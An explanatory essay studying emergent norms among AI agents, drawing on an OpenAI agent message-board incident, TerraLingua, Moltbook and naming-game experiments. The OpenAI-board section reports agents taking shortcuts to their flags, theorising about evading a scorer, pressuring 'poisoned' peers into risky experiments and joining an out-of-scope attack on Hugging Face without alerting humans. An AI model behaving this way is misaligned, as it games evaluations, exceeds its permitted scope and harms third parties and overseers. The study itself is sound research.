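Some agents became coordinators. The agent that started the board, PHASEONE10841, passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger compute budget. The newcomer called itself PHASEONE[big], where "[big]" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI redacted. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which delegated parts of the work in turn. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. It was never the only coordinator, and its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later.

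Wijk and colleagues at first misunderstood who was giving these orders. When "PHASEONE" came up in messages and reasoning traces, they thought it was a phase in one of the large projects, and they learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The mistake was easy to make because the board was full of plans and the word looks like ordinary English. The agent's name came from the name of the program it had to attack. The correction changes the whole picture of the group, because it shows that one member had influence over the others.

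The agents also developed rules for things they shared. An owner was responsible for a shared item, HOLD asked others to leave something alone, VETO blocked a proposal, and STOP called off an activity. In one case a shared item disappeared and its owner, B, did not answer. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore the item because only B was supposed to change it. D recalled that a third agent had once waited and then stepped in, so D announced a countdown during which others could object. Nobody objected, so D restored the item, and B later returned and thanked D. Like the people in Malinowski's real cases, D had to work out what was proper when the rule did not settle the matter.

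Other agents treated the rules more casually. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as permission. Another found that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD. It blamed a reckless or malicious agent and decided to undo the change and post a VETO. HOLD therefore passes the test for a norm, at least in this case, because an agent responded to a breach. But agents used the board much more often to share information or ideas than to coordinate work. In the week from 7 July, 3,810 messages opened with a word for coordinating work, such as HOLD, PLAN or CLAIM, compared with 37,386 that shared information or ideas. The count misses any HOLD that came later in a message.

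### What "poisoned" meant

The clearest example of an insider's term on the board was "poisoned". Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found a shortcut to their flags, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. An agent was poisoned if it had seen its flag through the shortcut. The other agents expected the scorer to find the flag's first appearance and disqualify the agent, whatever it did afterwards.

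"Poisoned" here is closer to "contaminated" than to "guilty". An outsider who translated it as "caught cheating" would be wrong, because nobody had caught these agents and some could be poisoned by accident. At least one message uses "poison" for something unrelated, so a simple word count would mix two meanings.

The term affected how agents treated one another. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at anything that contained their flag. When an unpoisoned agent asked about using an untested technique, another told it to wait, because its clean record was too valuable to risk. A poisoned agent seemed to have much less to lose. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would inform everyone else. One message to an agent called KAM1196A read, "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO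 scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". "Oracle" probably meant the information the experiment would produce.

KAM1196A had promised to take part in the experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. In its reasoning trace, the agent mentions its reluctance to throw away its remaining budget, fairness, the value of the result to others and its own poisoned state before deciding to go ahead. The investigators added this episode after losing access to the records and could not confirm whether the agent carried out the experiment. Even a complete trace would not show which of these considerations led to its decision. The argument about poisoning may have persuaded it, or it might have given in to any sufficiently insistent request.

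OpenAI had not set up the kind of scorer the agents feared, so none of them was poisoned in the sense they meant. But the category still helped determine who was warned and who was pressured to take risks, so it is some evidence of culture in the narrow sense. The evidence would be stronger if Wijk and colleagues had reported how many agents used the word and how each of them learned it.

### Why agents joined the attack

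On 11 July most of the activity on the board turned to Hugging Face, partly because agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it, though some may have joined only briefly. The investigators had an AI reader label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

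| Reason that the AI reader detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

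The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, loyalty to the group was a less common reason for joining than the report's summary suggests, since the summary lists a general inclination to help "peers" as one of two reasons. But the categories overlap, because information about the scorer would have helped everyone. Other parts of the transcripts contain better evidence of cooperation, where agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks.

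Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but these statements were a poor guide to what they did. Few showed restraint. One refused to take part. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but consulted the board first and dropped the idea when a colleague vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

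### Whether the agents told too grand a story

Rao warns that agents can tell a grander story about their situation than the facts support. Rao accepts that these agents were extremely capable hackers, but objects that they took a small cue and filled in the rest, like Walter Mitty, the James Thurber character whose daydreams turn ordinary errands into heroic adventures. The cue was a research paper's discussion of scoring. The agents developed it into a theory of a watchful scorer, which implied that some members were poisoned and that clean records were precious, and they organised large projects around this theory.

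The record supports Rao on the scorer. It is more mixed on the agents' talk of teams, owners, deadlines and vetoes, which Wijk and colleagues also thought sounded more orderly than the work sometimes was. A 40-second veto period is little more than show. But D did wait for objections before it acted, and the agent that wanted to send an email did obey the veto, so this vocabulary changed what some agents did.

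The agents also corrected some of their own stories. When their working environments began to restart without warning, they first blamed a shortage of memory, but dropped this explanation as others reported restarts it did not fit. One agent confidently forecast the next wave of restarts, and others soon pointed out that the forecast was wrong. The theory of the scorer was much harder to test, because the scorer ran only after an agent had finished its task and shut down. The agents seem to have been most prone to overlong stories where they could get little counterevidence.

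Rao applies the same warning to people who write about the incident, including those who call the board a "civilization", and to the AI readers. The proposed remedy is to separate what an agent did, how it described itself, what purpose the act served, and what the agent may have experienced. "It spent its remaining budget on an experiment that could benefit only others" is a fairly safe description, while "It sacrificed itself for its comrades" adds a good deal of interpretation. The agents did use the word "sacrifice", as in one agent's conclusion, "Sacrifice rational". An ethnographer should report it as an insider's term but not adopt it as an explanation. The essay comes from a part of Rao's newsletter that uses AI assistance, so a language model helped to shape this account too.

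### An automated anthropologist

*TerraLingua* uses AI readers by design, whereas the METR and Redwood investigators used them out of necessity. Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells that starts with 20 agents. Each agent loses a unit of energy at every time step and regains energy by eating food, which is scarce in most versions. It dies when its energy runs out, or after 100 steps at the latest. Agents can give or steal energy, reproduce, and send messages to others nearby. They can also create artefacts, pieces of text that may remain on the grid after the agents that wrote them die. All the agents run on the same DeepSeek model, with a prompt that describes each one as "an autonomous living being". If an agent writes about its legacy or its last breath, the theme may therefore come from the prompt.

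One run can produce thousands of artefacts. The researchers used Claude models, which they call the "AI Anthropologist", to read the logs from outside the simulation, where the models cannot influence the agents. For each agent, the AI Anthropologist labels acts such as altruism, deception and exploration, checks the labels against the log, and writes a short life history. For groups, software first measures how strongly agents are connected and divides them into communities, and the AI Anthropologist then looks for features such as shared norms and division of labour. It also scores each artefact's novelty from 0 to 5, infers which earlier artefacts influenced it, and assigns it to one of four categories, which range from simple information to rules and ideology.

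The researchers ran the core version of the world and seven variations five times each. A run could last up to 3,000 steps, but ended earlier if every agent died. The table shows the core version and five of the variations.

| Condition | Difference from the core version | Average length in steps | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | Prompt gives only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
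| Creative | Prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food as well as long memory | 419 | 3.70 |
| Inert | Agents cannot see or use existing artefacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

When the prompt urged agents to create, they neglected food and reproduction and soon died out. These figures come from simple counts, while the claims about culture mostly depend on the AI Anthropologist's judgement.

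The inert condition is the most useful for judging the links that the AI Anthropologist found between artefacts, because agents that cannot see artefacts cannot build on one another's directly. The longest chain of artefacts that seemed to descend from one another averaged 175 links in the core version and 51 in the inert version. The difference supports the claim that visible artefacts help agents build on earlier work, but 51 is surprisingly high for agents that cannot see artefacts. Some of those links may be genuine, because agents could remember their own artefacts and send messages about them. Others may be resemblances that the AI Anthropologist mistook for influence, and if so, the core figure probably includes such mistakes too. The average was highest with long memory, at 200, although *TerraLingua* presents the core version as the best setting for cumulative culture.

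The inert condition also produced the most labels for cultural norms, at 0.63 per community. *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms were not durable, since agents could not write them down for later generations. That is plausible, but the count of norms does not measure how long they lasted. Checking this would require following particular norms through the logs to see when agents stopped observing them.

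Two other findings have simpler problems. *TerraLingua* attributes the greater aggression within communities in the abundant world to plentiful food, but agents there also had longer memories, which could explain it too. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read its artefacts, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Part of this difference was built in, because the software had already used exchanges of artefacts to help decide which agents belonged to which community, so it is weaker evidence that communities had their own literature.

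The labels can also make artefacts sound more impressive than they are. One agent wrote a note called "energy sharing portal v1", telling others to share energy with the ordinary "give" action. The AI Anthropologist classified it as an emergent institution. Whether that label fits depends on how agents used the note. Its instructions were to choose the more complex category in a tie, which favoured generous classifications.

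As precautions, the researchers had the AI Anthropologist review its own labels, score the novelty of each artefact five times, and attach a confidence level to each inferred influence. They also say they compared its analyses with human assessments, but they give no figure in their main results for how often the two agreed.

### Checking one model's reading of another

An AI reader learned about societies from much the same kind of text as the agents it studies. If agents write in the style of a committee, the reader will recognise a committee, even when their decisions bind no one. The agents' words and the reader's interpretation then appear to confirm each other, but both may reflect a pattern learned from that text. The overlap was especially close at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol did the reading and about 5% of the agents ran on that model. Using Claude to read DeepSeek agents avoids having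 a model interpret copies of itself, but the two models still learned from similar text. Repeating a reading five times evens out random variation but does not remove any shared bias.

One remedy is blind human coding, in which people apply written definitions to a random sample of logs without seeing the AI reader's labels or knowing which condition each log came from. The sample must be random because letting an AI reader choose the passages would already shape the result. In the OpenAI case, an AI reader had selected most of the passages that people read closely.

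Researchers can then calculate how well the human and the AI reader agree. Simple percentages are misleading when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose that each of them finds a norm in 10 out of 100 logs, but they agree on only four of those. They also agree that 84 logs contain no norm, so their overall agreement is 88%. Two readers who each labelled 10 logs at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, corrects for this by comparing observed agreement (*p*ₒ) with the agreement expected by chance (*p*ₑ):

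κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.33 is poor, even though the two readers agree on 88% of the logs. Even a high score does not mean that either reader is right. Several people could have agreed perfectly that "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project and all been wrong.

Planted events help with that problem, because the researcher knows the answer in advance. Wijk and colleagues could do a similar check on the timing of actions. They estimated when each action took place, then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 of them, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. They had no such answers for meanings. A researcher could create some by adding invented episodes to a copy of the logs. Three agents might use a made-up word in the same way in one episode, and use a different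 made-up word for unrelated things in another. A good reader should recognize the first word as a shared term and not invent a custom to explain the second.

Researchers can also plant a text in a population of agents and follow what happens. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026), a promotional post about a public version of the simulation, describes how the company's team planted a satirical scripture containing six commandments about ranking well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but later agents expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. Another planted text, Omar Khayyam's *Rubaiyat*, had only five readers. The team knew exactly what each text said at the start, which makes later borrowings easier to recognise. But Cognizant does not explain how it checked its interpretation of the scripture's spread. Members of the public could also bring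 their own agents into the world, so people may have prompted some of the additions.

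## Ruling out human authorship, shared training and empty talk

An observer can read a record correctly and still be wrong about where a practice came from. When a group of agents seems to have developed a norm, there are three other possible explanations. A person may have written the rule or prompted an agent to write it. Each copy of the model might have followed the rule without ever meeting the others, because of their shared training. Or the agents may profess the rule without changing their behavior. Researchers encountered all three on Moltbook, the social network for agents that opened in late January 2026.

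### Moltbook and its religions

Moltbook is a discussion site similar to Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities called submolts, and humans may only watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, which connects a language model of the owner's choice to the owner's computer and accounts. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) describes the text files that set up such an agent. SOUL.md contains its principles, a memory file and daily logs carry information between sessions, and HEARTBEAT.md lists tasks to perform at intervals without waiting for the owner. When an agent joins Moltbook, it adds visiting the site to that list.

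Within days, agents seemed to have founded religions, governments and political movements. The blogger Scott Alexander collected early examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, including a manifesto for "The Claw Republic", a supposed first government of the site's agents. In a follow-up, *Moltbook*, he described the best-known religion, Crustafarianism, which had a First Prophet, 64 further prophets, five tenets and a growing scripture. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built the virtual café, studied 27,269 agents over nine days in *Agents in the Wild* and concluded that they had spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion. The team detected these institutions by keyword and counted almost 100,000 mentions of governance, but this method can't distinguish a government from a remark about one. Crustafarianism had only 153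 posts and 51 subscribers.

Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that many of the most popular posts about the site on X were fake. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Journalists at 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent.

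### Human authorship and the timing of posts

Li tried to separate human-driven from autonomous posting without relying on what the posts said. An agent left to itself wakes on a schedule, so its posts should come at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner may tell it to post at any moment. The method has four steps:

1. Put each author's posts in order of time, leaving out comments, which may be reactions to other agents.
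2. Measure the gaps between posts.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how much they vary, by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation.
4. Class the author as autonomous if the coefficient is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1, and as unclear in between.

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation of about 0.2, so their author counts as autonomous. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same mean but a coefficient above 1, so their author counts as human-influenced.

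Li published two versions of the results five days apart.

| | Li's version of 7 February | Li's version of 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| **Posts needed to classify an author** | 3 | 5 |
| **Authors classified** | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| **Autonomous** | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| **Unclear** | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| **Human-influenced** | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The human-influenced share rose by half when Li added four days of data and raised the minimum number of posts, so neither estimate is stable. The later version also leaves out the 82% of authors who had posted fewer than five times.

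Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted attention outside the site. None of these posts came from an author classed as autonomous, and the authors who first posted about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency did so at irregular intervals. Li concludes that humans probably staged the religions and manifestos through agents.

That conclusion depends on treating irregular timing as a sign of a human, and it often isn't. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) replies that an agent may wake off schedule because another agent mentioned it, because it hit a rate limit or because someone closed a laptop. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, once finds nothing worth posting, and later loses its connection for a day and a half. The gaps between its posts might be 4, 4, 8 and 40 hours, which give a coefficient of variation above 1 although nobody told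 it to post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports similar trouble with its own agents on Moltbook. Their sessions were scheduled every 20 minutes, but some had to be restarted by hand after rate limits or server problems, occasionally at a different frequency.

A larger study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), also shows that software can have very irregular timing. It examined the 100 most active agents still running after 40 days. Ninety-nine had irregular timing but were plainly automated, since the typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and for one agent it was 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so they don't test Li's classification directly.

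Regular timing has the opposite weakness: it can reveal owners who intervene from moment to moment, but not those who gave their instructions in advance. If an owner writes "found a religion and recruit for it" into SOUL.md, the agent will preach every four hours and Li's method will class it as autonomous.

Li's main evidence that the method works comes from an outage of about 44 hours, after which every agent needed a new login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after Moltbook reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that agents with attentive owners came back first. But the outage itself makes timing irregular. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 has a coefficient of variation between 1.4 and 1.5, and Li does not mention removing the long gap. Agents that posted soon before and soon after the outage could therefore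 look human-influenced regardless of how their owners ran them. Elsewhere, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before owners re-engaged, which contradicts the inference. The content of posts and the owners' accounts on X supported the classification by timing in the earlier version of the paper, but not in the later one.

Very fast posting is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. Lewis found that eudaemon_0, one of the site's most prominent agents, had posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, so nobody typed them into the site as they appeared. A person could still have chosen what the agent cared about. It campaigned for private messaging between agents, and Alexander discovered that its owner had built the messaging app it preferred.

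The most direct check is to find the first agent that used a rule and search everything people had given it, including its prompt, its personality file, the platform's instructions and its owner's messages. On Moltbook only the platform's instructions are public, but they are enough to settle one case. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found the phrase "my human" in about 9.4% of messages and suggested that it had emerged as a cultural norm. Li found that the platform's instruction file invited agents to "share something you helped your human with today", so they hardly needed one another to arrive at the phrase.

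Owners' prompts are much harder to find. Alexander searched for them and found four people or agents willing to discuss theirs. Most of these prompts amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it did so "while I slept". Alexander doubts that the religion grew without human guidance, but has no conclusive evidence.

If a person invented Crustafarianism, it would still be culture in the broad sense if agents then picked it up from one another's posts, but not if 64 owners each told an agent to become a prophet. Anyone counting converts also has to count owners, because one person can run many accounts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

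### How far agents responded to one another

Agents can share rules only if they pay attention to one another, and Holtz measured how much they responded to each other in Moltbook's first three and a half days. Of 115,031 comments, 93.5% received no reply. About a third of all messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16.1%. Of the links between agents, 19.7% were reciprocal, meaning that each agent had replied to the other.

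Later studies cover longer periods and mostly confirm that conversation was shallow.

| | Days covered | Agents | Depth of conversation | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 | 6,159 | 93.5% of comments got no reply | 19.7% |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 9 | 27,269 | 88.8% of comments replied to a post, not to another comment | 4.1% |
| Li's earlier version | 10 | 22,020 | 93.8% of comments replied to a post, not to another comment | 1.1% |
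| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 | 120,811 that posted | In 85.6% of threads, no comment got a reply | 3.3% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of agents that started a thread never commented in it. Of agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had become inactive by the end of the study, so membership was far less stable than in the AI Village. Comparisons with people are less reliable. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a figure of 22% for Twitter, but it measures who follows whom rather than who replies, and it is not far above Holtz's result. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how agents on the site describe themselves, has no human baseline and calls this its most important gap.

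Lewis accepts that agents' exchanges are fewer and flatter than people's, but points to some substantive replies. When an agent called SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had joined its cause, eudaemon_0 denied it within six minutes and called the claim "fabricated identity-grafting". This looks like a response to a breach, though it is only one case and the complaint came from the agent that was wronged.

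Agents on Moltbook can learn from one another even if they rarely reply. An agent can adopt a phrase from a post it never answers, just as the invented "harbour" label could spread through file names alone. But if agents were learning heavily from one another, one might expect their posts to grow more alike. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou found no such trend in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). The site's average content stabilised while individual agents remained varied. This is evidence against a general Moltbook culture, but such a broad measure could easily miss a small convention.

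The evidence is weaker for norms than for conventions. Agents constantly encountered spam but rarely objected to it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. Agents sometimes resisted more serious abuse. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classed 7.5% of responses to attack posts as defensive, but 17% discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical position.

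### Shared training and the method of exclusion

Even if no person wrote a rule, many agents may follow it only because they run on the same model. Primatologists faced a similar problem when they asked which habits of wild chimpanzees were cultural, and many of them adopted the method of exclusion. They list behaviours that are common in some communities and absent from others, strike out every difference that genes or habitat could explain, and count the rest as cultural.

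Whiten, Goodall and colleagues applied the method to seven long-term field sites in *Cultures in Chimpanzees* (1999) and were left with 39 behaviours. Nut-cracking is a standard example. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast crack nuts with stone or wooden hammers west of the Sassandra River but not east of it, even though both sides have nuts and suitable hammers and the animals belong to the same subspecies.

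For agents, the equivalent of genes is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to text, and the equivalent of habitat is whatever else people supply.

| Chimpanzees | Agents | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Weights | Use the same model in every group |
| Habitat | Prompts, platform instructions, tools, rate limits | Give every group the same set-up |
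| Other members of the community | Messages and files written by other agents | This is what should differ, so keep the groups apart |

If several groups of agents start out identical, never meet and end up with different words for a finished file, neither the weights nor the set-up can explain the difference. A researcher should also run agents alone, because a habit that lone agents develop as often as groups do is not evidence of a convention. Controlled experiments on conventions use comparisons like these.

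There is no parallel copy of Moltbook to compare it with, so observers have relied on rougher comparisons. Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and its comments were much like the other agents'. That suggests shared training, although his agent had read other agents' posts first. He also notes that Claude models drift into talk of "cosmic bliss" when left to converse in pairs. Emergence, a Moltbook religion with a lot of flowery language about awakening, might therefore appear among Claude agents that had never seen the site. Crustafarianism's lobsters probably came from the software the agents ran on, since OpenClaw was a lobster-themed assistant formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot.

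A more promising case is the contrast between *ikhlas* and *riya*, Islamic terms for sincerity and showing off. An agent whose owner used it for prayer-time reminders wrote about Islamic ideas, and eudaemon_0 adopted both terms and applied them to agents. Alexander knew of no other agent that had done anything similar, so shared weights are a poor explanation. He suspects that the messaging app kept the terms permanently in eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, eudaemon_0 still learned them from another agent, though by an unusual route.

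Changes to a platform can also look like changes in its agents' customs. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes. New rate limits and content filters altered agents' behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the checklist that agents carried out on each visit. When thousands of agents take up a practice on the same day, an observer should first check whether their instructions have changed.

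The comparison with chimpanzees fails in at least two ways. First, a model's weights contain traces of a great deal of human culture, whereas a chimpanzee's genes do not contain the customs of other chimpanzees. If two agents both say "amen", neither necessarily learned it from the other, yet it is hardly innate in the way a reflex is. Second, an agent's habitat is harder to distinguish from its companions than a chimpanzee's is, because platform instructions and other agents' advice both arrive as text. An agent may then summarise both in its memory file without recording who said what. Researchers have to trace each line back to its author before they can say whether it came from the agent's habitat or its companions.

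Agents allow a check that chimpanzees don't, because an owner can replace an agent's model and keep its memory files. This happened to a Moltbook agent called Pith, which wrote about its move to the model Kimi. A habit that survives the change probably depends more on the files than on the old model's weights, unless both models would have it without the files.

Critics of the method of exclusion, including Laland and Janik in *The Animal Cultures Debate* (2006), object that it can miss real social learning. Chimpanzees at different sites dip for ants with sticks of different lengths, and longer sticks are safer with more aggressive ants. The method excludes this difference because differences in the ants explain it. But a young chimpanzee may learn the right length by watching its mother. Animals often learn from one another how to deal with their habitat, so excluding everything that fits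 the habitat excludes much social learning. The method can also mistake the effects of genes or habitat for social learning, since nobody can be sure of having found every relevant difference in them.

The same problem arises with agents. The way the software sorted entries on OpenAI's message board explains why a "zz" prefix was useful, but not why agents chose "zz" over "zzz". A strict excluder would still attribute the prefix to sorting alone. Social learning and shared habits can also operate together. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which reviews earlier research on Moltbook, reports that agents drift from their assigned roles towards both behaviour typical of their training data and the kinds of post that others upvote.

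Better statistics on which agents resemble each other will not fully solve this. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis of Moltbook, cites a general result from sociology that observational studies of networks usually cannot separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of already similar individuals to connect. Direct evidence of transmission can separate the two, so the transcript of the agent that copied a mailbox on OpenAI's board supports social learning even though that agent might have invented mailboxes by itself, as two others did.

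### Empty talk and the Sabbath test

Agents may invent a rule and spread it among themselves without following it. Alexander proposes checking whether what agents say on Moltbook has real causes and effects. If an agent complains about a dull cryptocurrency project, is it actually working on one? If a religion forbids tool calls (actions taken through software, such as searching the web or editing a file) on the Sabbath, do its members stop making them, even in their ordinary work for their owners?

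The Sabbath is Alexander's invention, but the test would be simple to run with access to agents' logs. A researcher would count each member's tool calls on the Sabbath and on other days, before and after it joined, and compare them with non-members' calls. The comparison is needed because Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaks during North American and European business hours, so a quiet Sunday might only mean that people were not giving their agents work. Public data would allow half the test, since posting on Moltbook requires a tool call and any member that posts on the Sabbath has therefore broken the rule.

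Alexander found a natural test in a strike that some agents had planned for 1 March. They proposed to switch to open-source models for 24 hours in protest against the companies that supply closed ones. When he wrote his report, two agents had offered to join the organiser. Zerhoudi and colleagues record that daily posts fell by half after 1 March, but they attribute the fall to a redesign of Moltbook's heartbeat file. Someone who knew only the strike date and the number of posts could easily have thought the strike caused it.

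Other evidence suggests that what agents said on the site often didn't match what they did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the interests in their own profiles. One agent thanked another for a workflow that it said had ended weeks of debate about software design. Alexander points out that this kind of agent had existed for only a few weeks and could not have debated anything for that long.

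After the first weekend, he concluded that Moltbook was "not too real yet". Agents founded things and then abandoned them, mainly, he thought, because the models could not manage projects longer than a few hours. But by July, the agents on OpenAI's message board were organising work over several days, and some of their rules changed what other agents did.

A religion could fail the Sabbath test and still mean something, because many people break rules they sincerely accept. If members kept working on the Sabbath but reproached one another for it, the rule would have some force as a norm. A shared way of talking can also be a convention even if it affects only talk. A fall in tool calls would not be enough by itself to show that the religion had changed behavior, because an owner's instruction could have caused it.

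### Which result defeats which claim

| Check | Result | Claim it defeats | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the prompts, files and owner's messages of the first agent to follow the rule | The rule is there | Agents invented it | Other agents learned it from the first |
| Search the same material for every agent that follows it | Each received the rule from a person or the platform | Agents learned it from one another | Agents enforce it among themselves |
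| Run copies alone with the same prompts and tools | They follow the rule as often as agents in a group | The rule's frequency is evidence of a convention | Some agents copied it, if the logs show them doing so |
| Compare conduct before and after agents adopt the rule, and with agents that have not | Conduct does not change | The rule governs what they do | They share a way of talking |
| Look for visible breaches | Nobody responds | The rule is a norm | It is a convention |

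## Testing by experiment whether agents form conventions of their own

Whether a practice is a convention depends partly on what each member would have done if the others had behaved differently, and no record contains that. Suppose a transcript shows all six spreadsheet agents writing "harbour" on their finished files. If this is a convention, each of them would have written "final" in a folder where the other five wrote "final". The transcript can't show this because it covers only one folder, where everyone writes "harbour". A transcript in which one agent sees the label, reasons about it and copies it is good evidence of learning, but it doesn't show whether that agent would keep using the label if the others stopped.

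In an experiment, a researcher can change what the other agents do while keeping the model, prompt and tools the same, and observe how an agent responds. The researcher can also run the same population from the start twenty times.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests of this kind:

1. **Regularity.** Do members become more alike in the behaviour in question?
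2. **Social maintenance.** If members lose the means to reward or penalise one another, does the regularity disappear? One that never depended on other members may simply come from the surroundings, as when every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source.
3. **Multiple equilibria.** If the population runs many times under similar conditions, do different runs settle on different behaviour?

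Anagnou and Salge designed their tests for norms, so the tests require rewards or penalties, which a convention doesn't need. Repeated runs are directly relevant to conventions, because a convention must have had a workable alternative and repeated runs can show whether one existed. Anagnou and Salge compare two kinds of financial software that both produce social outcomes, only one of which could easily have been different. High-speed trading firms constantly react to one another, but they all end up racing towards the fastest speed that technology allows. In a simulated market, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and punish undercutting, and they settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical parameters.

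### The naming game

The usual experiment on conventions is the naming game, which researchers developed for robots and simple software agents long before language models. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006) describes how new words in human language compete for a while before almost everyone rather suddenly uses the same one.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted the game for language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which the journal Science Advances published in 2025. Their standard population has 24 agents running on one model, and ten letters of the alphabet serve as the possible names. Each encounter works as follows:

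1. Software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the ten letters in a new random order, and a record of its last five encounters. The record shows what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it scored.
3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50.
5. The result enters both agents' memories, and the software picks another pair.

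If an agent thinks its partner will choose a certain letter with probability *p*, its expected score from choosing that letter is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 50. If all ten letters seem equally likely at the start, *p* is 0.1 and the agent expects to lose 35 points. It does best by choosing the letter its partner is most likely to choose, which it can judge only from its own few encounters. The prompt doesn't mention a larger population, and no agent earns points for agreement across the group.

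Flint Ashery and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, whole populations came to use a single letter. Populations of three of the models did so by population round 15, a unit of time that grows with the size of the group, while those of the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. When agents chose from ten letters, separate runs could settle on different ones, so the game meets the test of multiple equilibria.

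This is good evidence that language models can form a convention without a leader, but weaker evidence that they do so outside the laboratory, because the rules in the prompt gave them points for matching. Anagnou and Salge criticise research that builds such stakes into agents, since it can't show what agents would act to protect or gain without them. Under the prompt, each agent also had to predict a player's next move, as though it were watching the game from outside.

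Random pairing is another simplification, because real agents meet some colleagues far more often than others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the game 432 times with 16 agents, using eight fixed networks. Whether a longer memory helped or hindered coordination depended on the network. Results from randomly paired agents that remember five encounters may therefore not apply to groups whose members meet in other patterns.

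### A bias that first choices do not reveal

All the letters in the game are equally useful, but populations chose some more often than others. Sometimes this was because individual agents already preferred a letter before they had any memory of the game. When the whole alphabet was available, for example, agents preferred "A", and populations always settled on it.

In a less obvious case, the agents could choose only Q or M. Before their first encounter, agents on all four models showed no detectable preference, yet their populations favoured one of the two letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1. Its agents chose M 50.8% of the time in the first encounter and 48.7% in the second, neither reliably different from half. In the third, they chose it 56.3% of the time, which is reliably above half.

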